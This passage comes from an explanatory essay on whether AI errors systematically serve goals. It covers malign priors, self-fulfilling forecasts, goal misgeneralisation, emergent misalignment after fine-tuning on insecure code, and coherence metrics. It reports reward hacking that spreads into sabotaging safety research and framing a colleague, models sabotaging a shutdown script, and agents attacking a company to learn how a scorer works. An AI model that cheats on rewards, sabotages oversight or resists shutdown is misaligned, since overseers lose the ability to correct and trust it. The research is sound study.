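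A reply under the post argues that the agents don't need to simulate everything, just as one of ten experts advising a government can guess how it decides whom to trust, and exploit that, without simulating the government. *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* reports some credence in the argument after earlier criticism, but with many reservations.

*“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* drops the universal prior from the argument. If some civilisation runs millions of simulations of rare, important decisions, anyone facing such a decision might conclude that they are probably in a simulation. They might then expect whatever the simulators want them to expect.

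### What carries over to trained networks

The argument doesn't transfer directly to neural networks. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts the parameters of one network step by step rather than comparing all possible programs. The trained network also uses far too little computation for each word to simulate a universe in which civilisations evolve, so it can't run the programs that cause the problem in the ideal case.

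Neural networks also depend on a prior, because their design and training method determine which of several answers that fit the data equally well they learn. In *Better priors as a safety problem*, Christiano argues that fitting a neural network implicitly uses a "wrong" prior, which makes networks need more data and generalise in ways that people wouldn't endorse. The model that relied partly on sand to recognise camels had this problem, although its errors involved no agents.

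A network could also reason about simulations without running any. *Conditioning Predictive Models* warns that a predictor might come to believe its training data was produced by a simulation, and then predict that the simulators will suddenly alter the world. This could happen if the network has learned to predict any source that would produce the same data, since that includes simulated sources, but not if it has learned to predict only the text that a particular physical process collects from the internet.

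The paper expresses the hope that a network won't represent the possibility that its prompt comes from a simulation, because doing so doesn't improve its predictions in training. But a network that had learned a very general search for explanations might consider it anyway. Careful prompts couldn't rule it out, since anything in a prompt could also occur in a simulation. The paper concludes that developers would probably have to inspect the network's internal workings.

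If a network expected such interventions at every word, its training loss would rise, so the expectation could survive training only if it applied to rare, important decisions.

The case for malign predictions is still theoretical. Nobody can run the universal prior, so nobody can observe whether simulated agents would control it. To demonstrate the problem convincingly in a neural network, researchers would need to find predictions that favoured the supposed simulators on important decisions, and show that neither the prompt nor the training text had suggested those answers.

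### Forecasts that make themselves true

A forecast can affect the outcome it predicts even if the predictor has no inner optimiser and simulates no agent. Suppose a bank's depositors trust a model's published forecast of the chance that the bank will fail this month. If the forecast is below 50%, most of them leave their money in the bank. If it is 50% or higher, they rush to withdraw it, and the bank runs out of cash.

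| Published forecast | Depositors' response | Actual chance of failure | Forecast that matches it | Average loss of that forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | Leave their money in the bank | 10% | 10% | 0.325 nats |
| 50% or higher | Withdraw their money | 99% | 99% | 0.056 nats |

Suppose that forecasts of 10% and 99% for a bank's chance of failing would both be accurate once people had reacted to them. Requiring only that the forecast match the actual chance doesn't determine which one a system publishes. The average loss is lower at 99%, because a nearly certain event is easier to predict. A system that chose the forecast with the lowest loss after publication would therefore publish 99% and almost certainly cause the bank to fail.

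In other cases, no forecast is accurate. Suppose a warning would lead the government to rescue the bank, so the chance of failure is 80% without a warning and 5% with one. A forecast of 80% would be far too high because it would prompt the rescue, and a forecast of 5% would be far too low because it wouldn't.

When a predictor is trained on old records, its forecasts don't affect its training data. *Conditioning Predictive Models* points out that training therefore gives the predictor no incentive either to consider its own influence or to ignore it. However, a language model's training text includes human reasoning about how forecasts affect events, so the model might learn to reason the same way.

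A predictor that ignores its influence can still have a large effect. If 12% of similar banks in its records failed, it publishes a 12% chance of failure and depositors stay calm. If the records come from a crisis in which 60% failed, it publishes 60% and causes a run. The result depends on which banks are in the records, and the predictor hasn't aimed at either outcome.

Retraining on the results can lock in whichever outcome came first. If the model first publishes 12%, then 10% of banks fail and its forecast settles at 10%. If it first publishes 60%, then 99% fail and its forecast settles at 99%. In performative prediction, the study of forecasts that affect what they predict, the 10% and 99% forecasts are both called stable because retraining no longer changes them. The performatively optimal forecast is the one with the lowest loss after its own effects, which here is 99%.

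Developers could accidentally introduce a preference for bank failures. If they released two models and kept the one with the lower loss, they would keep the one that caused bank runs.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* is most concerned about a predictor that looks for forecasts that will come true because it published them. Such a predictor would have a reason to prefer stable, predictable outcomes, which are not generally good. The paper notes that living people are harder to predict than dead ones. People might refuse to act on forecasts that look terrible, but this would favour forecasts that merely look good. Refusing also sometimes doesn't help the person who refuses. A shareholder who reads that a stock will fall is better off selling, although everyone would prefer the price to rise.

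These forecasts are also hard to recognize as errors. If a model gives a bank a 99% chance of failing and the bank fails, the forecast looks excellent on record. An investigator would have to ask what would have happened after a different forecast, and check whether the model's forecasts led to the same kind of outcome whenever several forecasts could have come true.

A predictor has the most freedom when it predicts its own output. If a language model recognises that it wrote the text so far, whatever it writes next is the most likely continuation, so every continuation is correct. porby accepts in the *FAQ* that such predictions could be unconstrained in principle, but argues that even a short prompt usually contains a lot of information about what should follow. Different prompts would lead to different self-consistent answers, and a model would need a persistent preference to steer them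 all toward one outcome.

This reply works well for ordinary text, where style and subject narrow down the answer. It is weaker for the bank, because the prompt could describe the bank in great detail without favouring 10% over 99%. But pre-training doesn't reward a network for choosing the more predictable outcome, so a consistent preference for bank runs would need another cause.

One remedy is to ask what would happen if nobody saw the forecast. *Conditioning Predictive Models* suggests that people commit in advance to ignoring the forecast whenever a random number generator gives a particular result, and then ask the model to predict what would happen in that case. Another remedy is to ask only about the past, which a forecast can't change. Neither fully removes the problem if other AI systems guess what the model would have said and people act on those guesses. The paper therefore suggests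 asking instead about worlds with no powerful AI systems.

### Requests that suggest a dangerous author

A language model predicts what would follow a prompt, so it has to estimate, at least implicitly, who could have written the text. In 1990, an exceptionally strong chess game was most likely played by two brilliant people. *Conditioning Predictive Models* points out that by 2022, a sufficiently strong game almost certainly involved a computer. As AI systems improve, more kinds of excellent work will be evidence of an AI author, and that author might not be safe.

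The paper's example is a request for a full solution to the problem of making advanced AI safe. Suppose the model gives people a 1 in 10,000 chance of writing a convincing one within a year. It also gives a 1 in 1,000 chance that a hostile, highly capable AI will exist, and a 20% chance that such an AI would publish a convincing but manipulative solution:

- convincing solution by people: 1 in 10,000
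- convincing solution by a hostile AI: 1/1,000 × 20% = 2 in 10,000

If a convincing solution exists, there is a two in three chance that a hostile AI wrote it, so the model would usually predict the manipulative version. If the model assigned only a 1 in 100,000 chance to a hostile AI existing, the chance that one wrote the solution would fall to about 2%. The paper concludes from this kind of reasoning that the method is safest in a world where dangerous AI was unlikely anyway.

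The language model can be dangerous without being as capable as the AI it predicts. *Conditioning Predictive Models* compares it to a human researcher doing their best to act as a hostile superintelligence would. That person's advice would be unsafe to follow, even though they have only human abilities. The training data don't need to contain any text by a hostile AI either, as long as the model can represent the possibility that one exists.

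The paper includes a small, harmless demonstration in which GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, wrote an article about the future of AI and then attributed it to "an AI writer". When asked about the author at the beginning, it named "Sophia" instead. This suggests that the model used the article's content or style to guess its author. But OpenAI had fine-tuned this version as an assistant, which may have made it more likely to mention AI, and the researchers got different outputs when they repeated the test later. The example also doesn't show whether the model would predict a hostile author.

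If a hostile AI is the most likely author, the dangerous text is an accurate prediction, just as a model can accurately predict a character's lie. But the model could overestimate how likely a hostile AI author is, perhaps because its training text contains so many stories about hostile machines. This error would be systematic and its result dangerous, but it would come from the stories rather than from a goal, and it should shrink if developers removed those stories from the training data.

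Users can reduce the risk by asking for work that people could plausibly have done. *Conditioning Predictive Models* also advises against asking for more than the model can deliver, because an impossible request makes the model more likely to predict what an AI would write, without improving the answer. It suggests making requests gradually more ambitious and stopping when the quality no longer improves. Including dates and web addresses in the training data could also help, since users could then ask for text from a particular source and period.

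The characters a model simulates in response to unrelated prompts would usually have no reason to share a goal, as porby argues about "islands" of agent-like behaviour. Requests for superhuman work could be an exception. For many of them, the model might predict what a powerful AI would write, and it would base that prediction on the same stories and essays each time. Its answers to very different requests could then favour similar goals even if the model had no goal of its own.

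porby also warns in the *FAQ* that the forces that keep a predictor focused on prediction don't apply to the characters it simulates. If developers strongly optimise one of those characters for a goal without extreme care, porby expects that it "will probably not end well".

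## Do reward training and narrow fine-tuning give errors a goal?

After pre-training, developers optimise the character of nearly every chatbot by fine-tuning it to behave like an assistant and rewarding it for good answers. Two steps of the argument about predictors may then fail. A model rewarded for outcomes can get more reward by steering later events, and narrow fine-tuning data lack the conflicting aims found in a broad collection of text.

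Reinforcement learning makes the actions that came before a high reward more likely. Suppose a video game's only reward is 10 points for a coin at the end of each level. Jumping over a pit near the start earns nothing by itself, but training makes the jump more likely because attempts that included it reached the coin more often.

Ordinary fine-tuning still compares each word with a recorded answer, so it doesn't reward steering. But if all the answers could have come from the same kind of person, nothing in the data keeps that person's other traits out of the model's answers on other subjects. porby granted that a network trained to predict one person perfectly would have that person's goals. A few thousand similar answers at the end of training may have a similar but weaker effect.

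### The agent that ran past the coin

CoinRun is a game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. They then put the coin in random places. The agents still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

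Going right and going to the coin had earned the same reward throughout training, and going right was apparently easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues call the result goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but appears to pursue something other than what training rewarded. They contrast it with a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. We would expect capability failures if unfamiliar inputs simply made a network act incompetently.

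The reward in this experiment was correct, unlike the reward models that overrate long answers. The problem was that the coin was always at the end of the level during training. When the researchers placed the coin randomly in only 2% of the training levels, the agents became much better at going for it, and more random placement helped further. Random placement helped less in a similar experiment with a mouse and a piece of cheese. The cheese appeared at random within a region in the upper right of a maze, and the agent kept using location as a guide until that region was quite large.

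Langosco and colleagues also tested what the CoinRun agent was heading for. They made the wall at the end of the level permeable, and in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept moving right. The part of the agent that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, so it had learned a different substitute for the coin than the part that chooses actions.

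Later work suggests that the agent's goal is quite simple. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent collected 59.13% of randomly placed coins, only slightly more than the 55.50% that a baseline agent collected. Better avoidance of monsters and lava could explain the difference. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found signs that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all.

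The agent's errors still meet the standard for goal-directed bias used so far, because its jumps and detours differ from level to level but each helps it reach the same place. A rule such as "go right and jump over whatever is in the way" might produce much of this behaviour without any search inside the network. Langosco and colleagues say their work doesn't demonstrate an inner optimiser.

### One agent, two kinds of failure

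*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that failed in both ways, depending on what changed. The agent moved through a simulated landscape and earned rewards for visiting coloured spheres in an order it didn't know at first. During training, an expert bot often visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow the bot.

The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed the anti-expert past every obstacle and received repeated penalties, although it could have noticed the problem from its past rewards, which it received as an input. In a separate test, the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, and the agent got stuck near the top of the map.

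Both situations were outside the training distribution, but the agent flailed only when its view was upside down. With a new guide, it could still navigate. It competently followed the anti-expert and earned a large negative reward, while standing still or moving at random would usually have earned 0 or 1.

Langosco and colleagues measured this difference in a simple grid world. They compared how probable a path would be if the mover were heading for some square with how probable it would be if the mover were following an arbitrary rule. A path to the place where the goal had been in training was about 8 million times more probable if the mover was heading for a square. When the mover got stuck, its path was about 20 times more probable if it was following an arbitrary rule.

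Both papers used small worlds, and several of their examples were designed to produce the failure. They show that reward training can cause competent errors, but they don't estimate how often it does. Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that more varied training prevented the failure. But they point out that developers can't vary every condition that stays fixed during training, because they don't know in advance which ones will matter.

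### Insecure code and bad advice

Language models can also carry a habit from one subject to others. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice on eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. They tested the models on 44 questions from the earlier study, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. When asked for quick ways to make money,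 GPT-4o trained on incorrect car advice gave a list that began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

The controls are the most informative part of this research. The table combines Wang and colleagues' results with two controls from the original study, as described in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025).

| Fine-tuning data | Malicious answers on other subjects |
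|---|---|
| Insecure code, with no explanation | Yes |
| Secure code | No |
| Insecure code that the user requested for teaching | No |
| Incorrect advice on any of eight subjects | Yes, more than with insecure code |
| Correct advice on the same subjects | No |
| Health advice, 25% of it subtly incorrect | Yes |
| Code, 75% of it insecure | Yes, mildly |

The recorded answers in the third row were the same as in the first, and only the user's request differed. So the malicious answers depend on what writing insecure code implies about the writer, not on the code itself.

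Rates of misaligned answers vary a lot between studies. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three fine-tuned models on 168 questions outside their training subject, with eight answers to each. All three gave acceptable answers most of the time, but 26.8% of answers were misaligned after training on bad medical advice, 34.5% after bad financial advice and 27.3% after bad sports advice.

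Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that such figures need more careful controls. Researchers usually have another language model judge the answers. When Gupta and colleagues scored one set of answers with different judges and thresholds, the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned a small Llama model on harmless but odd data. After training on unpopular aesthetic preferences, 5.88% of its coherent answers were misaligned, and after training on toilet humour and similar themes, 4.52% were. A rate of around 5% may therefore reflect only that the fine-tuning data were unusual. Rates near 30% are harder to explain this way, although the studies used different models and questions.

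### Why the answers fit together

Many of the fine-tuned models' answers sound like the same sort of villain. If fine-tuning had only damaged the models, we would expect incoherent answers or ordinary mistakes. Wang and colleagues looked for the cause inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into components that each respond to a recognisable pattern. They found ten components that strongly affected misalignment. The one with the strongest effect responded to speech by morally dubious characters, and several others responded to sarcasm.

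When the researchers strengthened the villain component in the original GPT-4o, the model gave misaligned answers. Weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed such answers. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar components in four openly available models. Strengthening a single component produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They searched a million web documents for the origin of these components and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

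Wang and colleagues propose that pre-training teaches a model many characters, and that fine-tuning strengthens whichever ones make the new answers more likely. A simplified calculation shows how fast this could happen. Suppose a model gives a 99% chance that a careful assistant is writing and a 1% chance that a malicious one is. The careful assistant writes insecure code without a warning 1% of the time, and the malicious one does so 50% of the time. After one such answer, the chance of a malicious writer is:

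(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.01) = 34%

After two examples of insecure code, the chance that the character is malicious is 96%. The malicious character also has opinions about ruling the world, so those opinions now appear too. If the user had asked for insecure code to teach a class, both characters would have supplied it, and the chance would have stayed at 1%. Real fine-tuning adjusts parameters instead of doing this calculation, but the example explains the result of the control with teaching requests.

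Giordani instead proposes that fine-tuning wears away the model's earlier safety training, so its old behaviour returns. In one example, a base model and the model fine-tuned on insecure code gave similar probabilities to an answer about wanting to kill people, while the ordinary assistant version gave it a much lower probability. Giordani reports the same pattern on larger sets of answers.

One experiment by Wang and colleagues counts against the simplest version of this account. They fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and it became about as misaligned as the normal version. Fine-tuning had little safety training to wear away, though the model had still learned to act as a helpful assistant. The two accounts are partly compatible, because weakening the assistant would make the other characters that the base model can write more likely to appear.

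Wang and colleagues also rewarded a reasoning model, o3-mini, for wrong answers, and it became broadly misaligned. A reward is a single number and carries much less information than a written answer, so they take this result as a sign that the training activated something the model had already learned. The model's written reasoning sometimes included references to playing a different character, such as a "bad boy".

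### How far a habit spreads

Two papers from 2026 suggest that the spread follows regular patterns. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe advice or flattery about one subject and measured the same behaviour on others. The two rates were related by:

Φ⁻¹(rate on another subject) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on the training subject)

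Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. The constants α and β depend on the two subjects. With invented values of α = −0.5 and β = 0.6, a model that gives unsafe medical advice half the time would give unsafe home-repair advice about 31% of the time. If the medical rate rose to 90%, the home-repair rate would rise to about 61%.

For each pair of subjects, a single line fitted all five models quite well, with an R² of at least 0.9 in the 14 main comparisons. Predictions for a model left out of the calculation were less accurate for unsafe advice (median R² of 0.67) than for flattery (0.94). Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along the line. For unsafe advice, changing only the last few layers of the network produced a flatter line, so the habit spread less.

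Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, asked why some habits stay in the context where a model learned them. They fine-tuned 120 models on four behaviours, including mentioning goblins, each under one of 15 system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. Before fine-tuning, they measured how much each prompt changed the model's internal state compared with no special instructions. The smaller the change, the more widely the new behaviour tended to spread, with average correlations of 0.72 for one type of model and 0.59 for another. A model that learned to mention goblins under a "helpful assistant" prompt then mentioned them almost everywhere.

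OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes how the company's models, starting with GPT-5.1, began to mention goblins and gremlins often in their answers. OpenAI traced this to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, where a reward had accidentally favoured metaphors about such creatures. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, this personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. The remaining third came from responses that did not use the personality.

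This error came from a reward, recurred across several generations of models and spread well beyond its original context. It still had no apparent goal, because nothing in the world depends on how often a chatbot mentions goblins. Reward training can therefore produce systematic errors that serve no goal.

### When learned cheating spreads

Reward hacking means earning a reward without doing the intended task, for example by making a program pass its tests when it doesn't work. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that models which learned reward hacking on coding tasks also began to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals.

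Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the main result with Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available model. They gave it 103 coding problems with wrong tests, so that an honest solution would fail, and included hints about how to cheat. One way to cheat was to end the program before any test ran. By the end of training, the models that learned to cheat did so nearly 100% of the time.

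The researchers then tested the models in unrelated scenarios. In one, the model is a trading assistant at an investment firm that will expand its AI trading programme if one more human manager breaks the rules. The model can frame a colleague by inventing a violation. Overall misalignment rose as the models learned to cheat, but not in runs where they never learned to. As another control, the researchers trained models on a version of the problems without the loopholes.

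Telling the models in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable in this case prevented most of the effect. The models still cheated, but their misalignment scores stayed close to those of models that had never learned to cheat. This matches the result for insecure code requested for teaching. A model that cheats with permission is following instructions, so its cheating doesn't suggest a dishonest character. But the remedy may not be reliable, because Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from it in another replication.

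Jose and Stastny also tried to change the models' view of cheating before they learned to cheat, by training Llama on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find faults. The resulting model praised cheating and defended it in debates, but these stated opinions were a poor guide to how it would generalise. After it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 in separate runs compared with 0.25 to 0.36.

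The effect isn't always this broad. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding tasks, it gave no misaligned answers to their 44 questions, but it did become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. The spread of cheating also seems preventable in some settings. Zhao and colleagues penalized the model for drifting from its original persona, which cut cheating from 42–55% to at most 0.2% and kept the accuracy gains.

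Cheating can also extend beyond the task. When OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, their motive seemed to be to find out how a test's scorer worked, according to an August investigation by the evaluation organisation METR. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* summarises that investigation.

### Do the misaligned answers serve one goal?

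A shared character explains why the answers sound alike, but the answers don't clearly favour a shared outcome. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice. Telling a user to rob a bank does not help a model gain control. Narrowly fine-tuned models also tend to contradict themselves, which would be odd for a system with a settled plan.

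The trading assistant scenario is stronger evidence of a goal, because framing a colleague would produce a specific result that benefits the AI. But the scenario supplies the motive and the opportunity, so a model playing a villain could act on those cues without having had any goal beforehand. To find a persistent goal, researchers would have to see the model work toward the same outcome in scenarios that suggest other outcomes.

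The plan harms the colleague equally whether it is the model's own or a character's, so developers need to know what later training rewarded and which character that training made the default.

### What this means for the original predictor

These results show that models learn to imitate villains during pre-training, and that a fairly small amount of further training can make a model act like one. They don't show that pre-training alone produces errors that serve a goal, because the CoinRun agent was never a predictor in the sense used here, and the main fine-tuning experiments began with models that developers had already turned into assistants.

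Removing the villainous character can take even less training. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, then on secure code. After 120 secure examples, only 0.1% of its answers were still misaligned. Correct health advice worked almost as well, although it had nothing to do with programming. These results fit a change in the model's default character better than a goal that the network protects. Wang and colleagues caution that other kinds of misalignment may be harder to reverse.

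One of Shah and colleagues' examples comes closer to testing a predictor. They gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten sample dialogues in which a computer evaluates expressions such as x + y − 3. Each expression contained two unknowns, so the computer always asked for their values before it answered. When the researchers asked Gopher to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?"

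Shah and colleagues classify this as goal misgeneralisation because the model behaves as if it aims to ask at least one question. Their definition doesn't require a desire or goal inside the network. An explanation without a goal works at least as well. In all ten sample dialogues, the computer asked questions first, and Gopher continued that pattern even though the prompt also said to give the answer once all the values were known. Adding a few sums without unknowns to the dialogues would probably have removed this behaviour.

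## How can one measure whether errors serve a goal?

A single odd reply like Gopher's can't show whether a model has a goal, so researchers analyse many answers. Some repeat a question and measure how much the model's answers vary. Others check whether its errors favour a particular outcome. Repeating questions is easier and has produced more data, but it reveals less about goals.

### Repeating a question thirty times

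Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI models fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" whose actions further no goal at all. They measured the share of a model's error that is variance, which they call error-incoherence:

error-incoherence = total variance / total error

A score of 0 means the model makes the same errors every time, and a score of 1 means all of its error comes from variation between its answers.

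The experiments described earlier compared separate training runs. Hägele and colleagues instead asked one trained model each question at least 30 times. For multiple-choice questions, they also put ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt and collected three answers with each set.

Their main measure splits the log loss with the KL divergence:

average error = KL(right answer, average prediction) + average KL(average prediction, single prediction)

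The first term is the bias and the second is the variance. The average is a geometric mean, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a model gives the right one of two options a probability of 90% on one attempt and 50% on the next. The average prediction gives that option 75%. The bias is 0.29 nats, the variance is 0.11 nats, and error-incoherence is 0.28.

The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the openly available Qwen3 models. The tasks included graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench), and questions about AI safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. On one question about disconnection, Sonnet 4 switched between the two options on almost every attempt, but the researchers chose this example because its variance was among the highest.

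In every setting, error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Longer reasoning usually means a harder question, so Hägele and colleagues also divided the answers to each question into a shorter and a longer half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer half.

This doesn't show that long reasoning causes inconsistent errors, because a model that is unsure on one attempt may both reason for longer and be more likely to change its answer. When the researchers set a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4, which suggests that length alone isn't the cause.

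The results for model size were mixed. As Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, their errors became more consistent on easy MMLU questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, although the latter trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but the errors of Meta's Llama 3 models did not become less consistent on hard questions.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, it will probably fail inconsistently rather than in pursuit of a stable goal. They expect such failures to resemble industrial accidents.

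### Better models can score as more incoherent

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, argue that this measure can give misleading results. Their criticism applies most directly to the comparisons between model sizes, where each attempt produced a single letter and not a set of probabilities. Let g be the share of attempts that give the right answer, and m the share that give the model's most common answer. Then, approximately:

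- error = (1 − g) × L
- bias = (m − g) × L
- variance = (1 − m) × L

L is the penalty for a wrong answer, about 27.6 nats, and it cancels out of the ratio. The formulas take this form because the geometric mean of all-or-nothing answers puts nearly all its probability on the most common answer. If that answer is right, the bias is zero and every error counts as variance.

| Twenty answers to one question | Error | Bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
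|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 right, 2 wrong | 0.1 L | 0 | 0.1 L | 1 |
| 12 on the same wrong option, 8 right | 0.6 L | 0.2 L | 0.4 L | 0.67 |
| 20 on the same wrong option | L | L | 0 | 0 |

The model in the first row seems quite coherent, yet it gets the highest possible incoherence score. Graham and colleagues also scored invented answers with the original study's code. Nine answers split evenly among three options scored 0.940, while four right answers, three on one wrong option and two on the other scored 0.997. A model that slightly prefers the right answer can therefore score as more incoherent than one that guesses evenly.

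The same effect can produce a trend across model sizes. Suppose two models answer ten questions 20 times each. The weaker model always gives the same wrong answer to five questions and gets each of the other five right 14 times out of 20. It makes 130 errors, and 30 of them differ from its usual answer to the question, so its error-incoherence is 30/130, or 0.23. The stronger model always gives the same wrong answer to one question and gets each of the other nine right 18 times out of 20. It makes 38 errors and departs from its usual answers less often, 18 times, but its error-incoherence is higher, at 18/38, or 0.47.

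Other formulas have the same problem. Hägele and colleagues obtained similar results with the Brier score, which uses squared differences between probabilities. On a question with two options and all-or-nothing answers, error-incoherence under the Brier score equals accuracy. The measure for software repairs has the same property for each unit test, a small automatic check of the code. If a test passes in a share p of the runs, its error is 1 − p and its variance is p(1 − p), so the ratio of variance to error is p.

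Graham and colleagues then reanalysed the answers of Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models with four other measures, including how often two attempts at a question disagree and how often an answer differs from the model's usual one. On the hardest fifth of MMLU questions, all four measures fell from the smallest model to the largest in every family. They found the same on GPQA.

Both findings can be true. In the invented example, the stronger model contradicts itself less often, even though variation makes up a larger share of its errors. Hägele and colleagues state that a model can make fewer errors and have higher error-incoherence. The measure describes a model's remaining errors, so it is poor evidence that larger models behave less coherently.

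This criticism applies less to the finding about reasoning length. Models were less accurate on questions that took longer, which by itself should have lowered their scores. But most errors on easy questions could come from a few that the model always gets wrong, perhaps because the answer key is mistaken, and this might explain the finding instead. Hägele and colleagues assume for simplicity that the answer keys contain no mistakes.

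### Looking for contradictions

Graham and colleagues, who also designed their own test, argue that a coherent model can still give varying answers if a question is ambiguous or if the model has no preference between the options. In one experiment they cite, models sabotaged a script that would have shut them down before they finished a task. The resistance largely disappeared when other researchers stated clearly in the prompt that allowing the shutdown took priority, so much of the apparent self-preservation had come from conflicting instructions.

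To limit both problems, they wrote 175 short, clear questions that either had high stakes or had an obviously good answer. One asks whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. They asked each model every question 20 times, and Claude Opus 4.8 sorted the answers into groups that no single speaker could sincerely hold together. The score is the entropy of these groups:

H = −Σ pₖ × ln(pₖ)

Here pₖ is the share of answers in group k. H is 0 if all 20 answers are compatible and 0.69 nats if ten contradict the other ten.

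Sixteen ordinary models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged about 0.06 nats. Narrowly fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 scored between 0.10 and 0.85 nats higher. The version trained on insecure code gave five incompatible descriptions of itself when asked who it was. Another version, trained on harmless facts that together match Adolf Hitler's biography, was as likely to answer "Hitler" to "Who am I?" as to "Who are you?"

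These contradictions are evidence that such models have no settled goal. When asked about unintended goals, the insecure-code model generated one answer that it wanted maximum power and another that it wanted to make the world a better place. But the two most incoherent models' scores also fell by 16 and 20 percentage points on a school mathematics test, so some of their contradictions may reflect general damage.

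The scores for ordinary models also call for caution. Graham and colleagues acknowledge that the questions resemble ones that developers train assistants to answer consistently. The model that judged the answers was also one of the models tested, although a smaller judge agreed with it in 92% of cases on whether a set of answers contained one position or several.

Another test, with 20 factual questions, comes closer to measuring direction. Each question had a neutral version and two versions with an irrelevant detail. For example, a user who asks whether detox teas remove toxins might sell the teas or have no stake in the answer. The researchers separated the variation linked to these details from the variation among answers to the same version. In the models whose answers varied noticeably, the second kind was several times larger, so most of the variation was scatter unrelated to who was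 asking.

### Consistency is not a goal

Neither study settles porby's claim, partly because neither chose its tasks to be far from the models' training data. Hägele and colleagues used popular benchmarks, and Graham and colleagues used questions like those in existing safety tests. Also, most of the models were assistants or reasoning models, not pure predictors.

Variation among one model's repeated answers is also distinct from variation between separately trained models. If each model from McCoy's 100 training runs applied its own rule every time, error-incoherence within each model would be low even though the models disagreed with each other.

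A pure predictor should often give different answers to the same prompt. A base model that continues "The coin landed on" should write "heads" on about half its attempts, and one that continues "My name is" should give many different names. A contradiction test would score this as severe incoherence, even though the model would be predicting correctly.

The larger difficulty is that consistent errors need not serve a goal. The forecaster with the faulty thermometer and the one who wants to sell power would both have an error-incoherence of 0 if each always gave the same forecast for a given day.

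Inconsistent errors can also serve a goal. A programmer could sabotage every program by making it fail one of its ten unit tests, chosen at random. Each test would pass in 90% of the runs, so error-incoherence would be 0.9 and the failures would look like accidents, even though they all serve the same purpose.

Both studies could miss rare errors. If a model makes a harmful error once in 1,000 attempts, 20 attempts have only a 2% chance of revealing it.

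### Comparing predictions with the truth

porby has proposed more direct tests, in the same essay as the original guess about errors. One compares a model's probabilities with the true ones and asks whether the gap leans toward what a reward-seeking system would choose. It needs a value network, as in offline reinforcement learning, to estimate the expected reward of each output. porby describes the idea in words, but a simple formula for it is:

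lean = Σ (model's probability − true probability) × expected reward

To calculate a model's lean, multiply the error in each output's predicted probability by the expected reward after that output, then add the results for all possible outputs. For example, suppose a story has reached a committee's vote, and the true chance of approval is 60%. The reward is 1 if the story ends with an AI system still running and 0 otherwise. The chance of this ending is 70% after approval and 20% after rejection. A model that gives approval a probability of 65% has a lean of 0.05 × 0.7 − 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.025. A single positive lean is not evidence of a goal, but an average clearly above zero over thousands of unrelated stories would need an explanation.

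The same calculation distinguishes the power-selling forecaster from the other two weather forecasters introduced at the beginning. Each degree of error counts as positive if it makes readers buy more power and negative if it makes them buy less. The average is +1 for the random forecaster, 0 for the always-low forecaster and +8 for the power-selling forecaster. Over only six days, random errors of this size would typically give an average between about −4 and +4.

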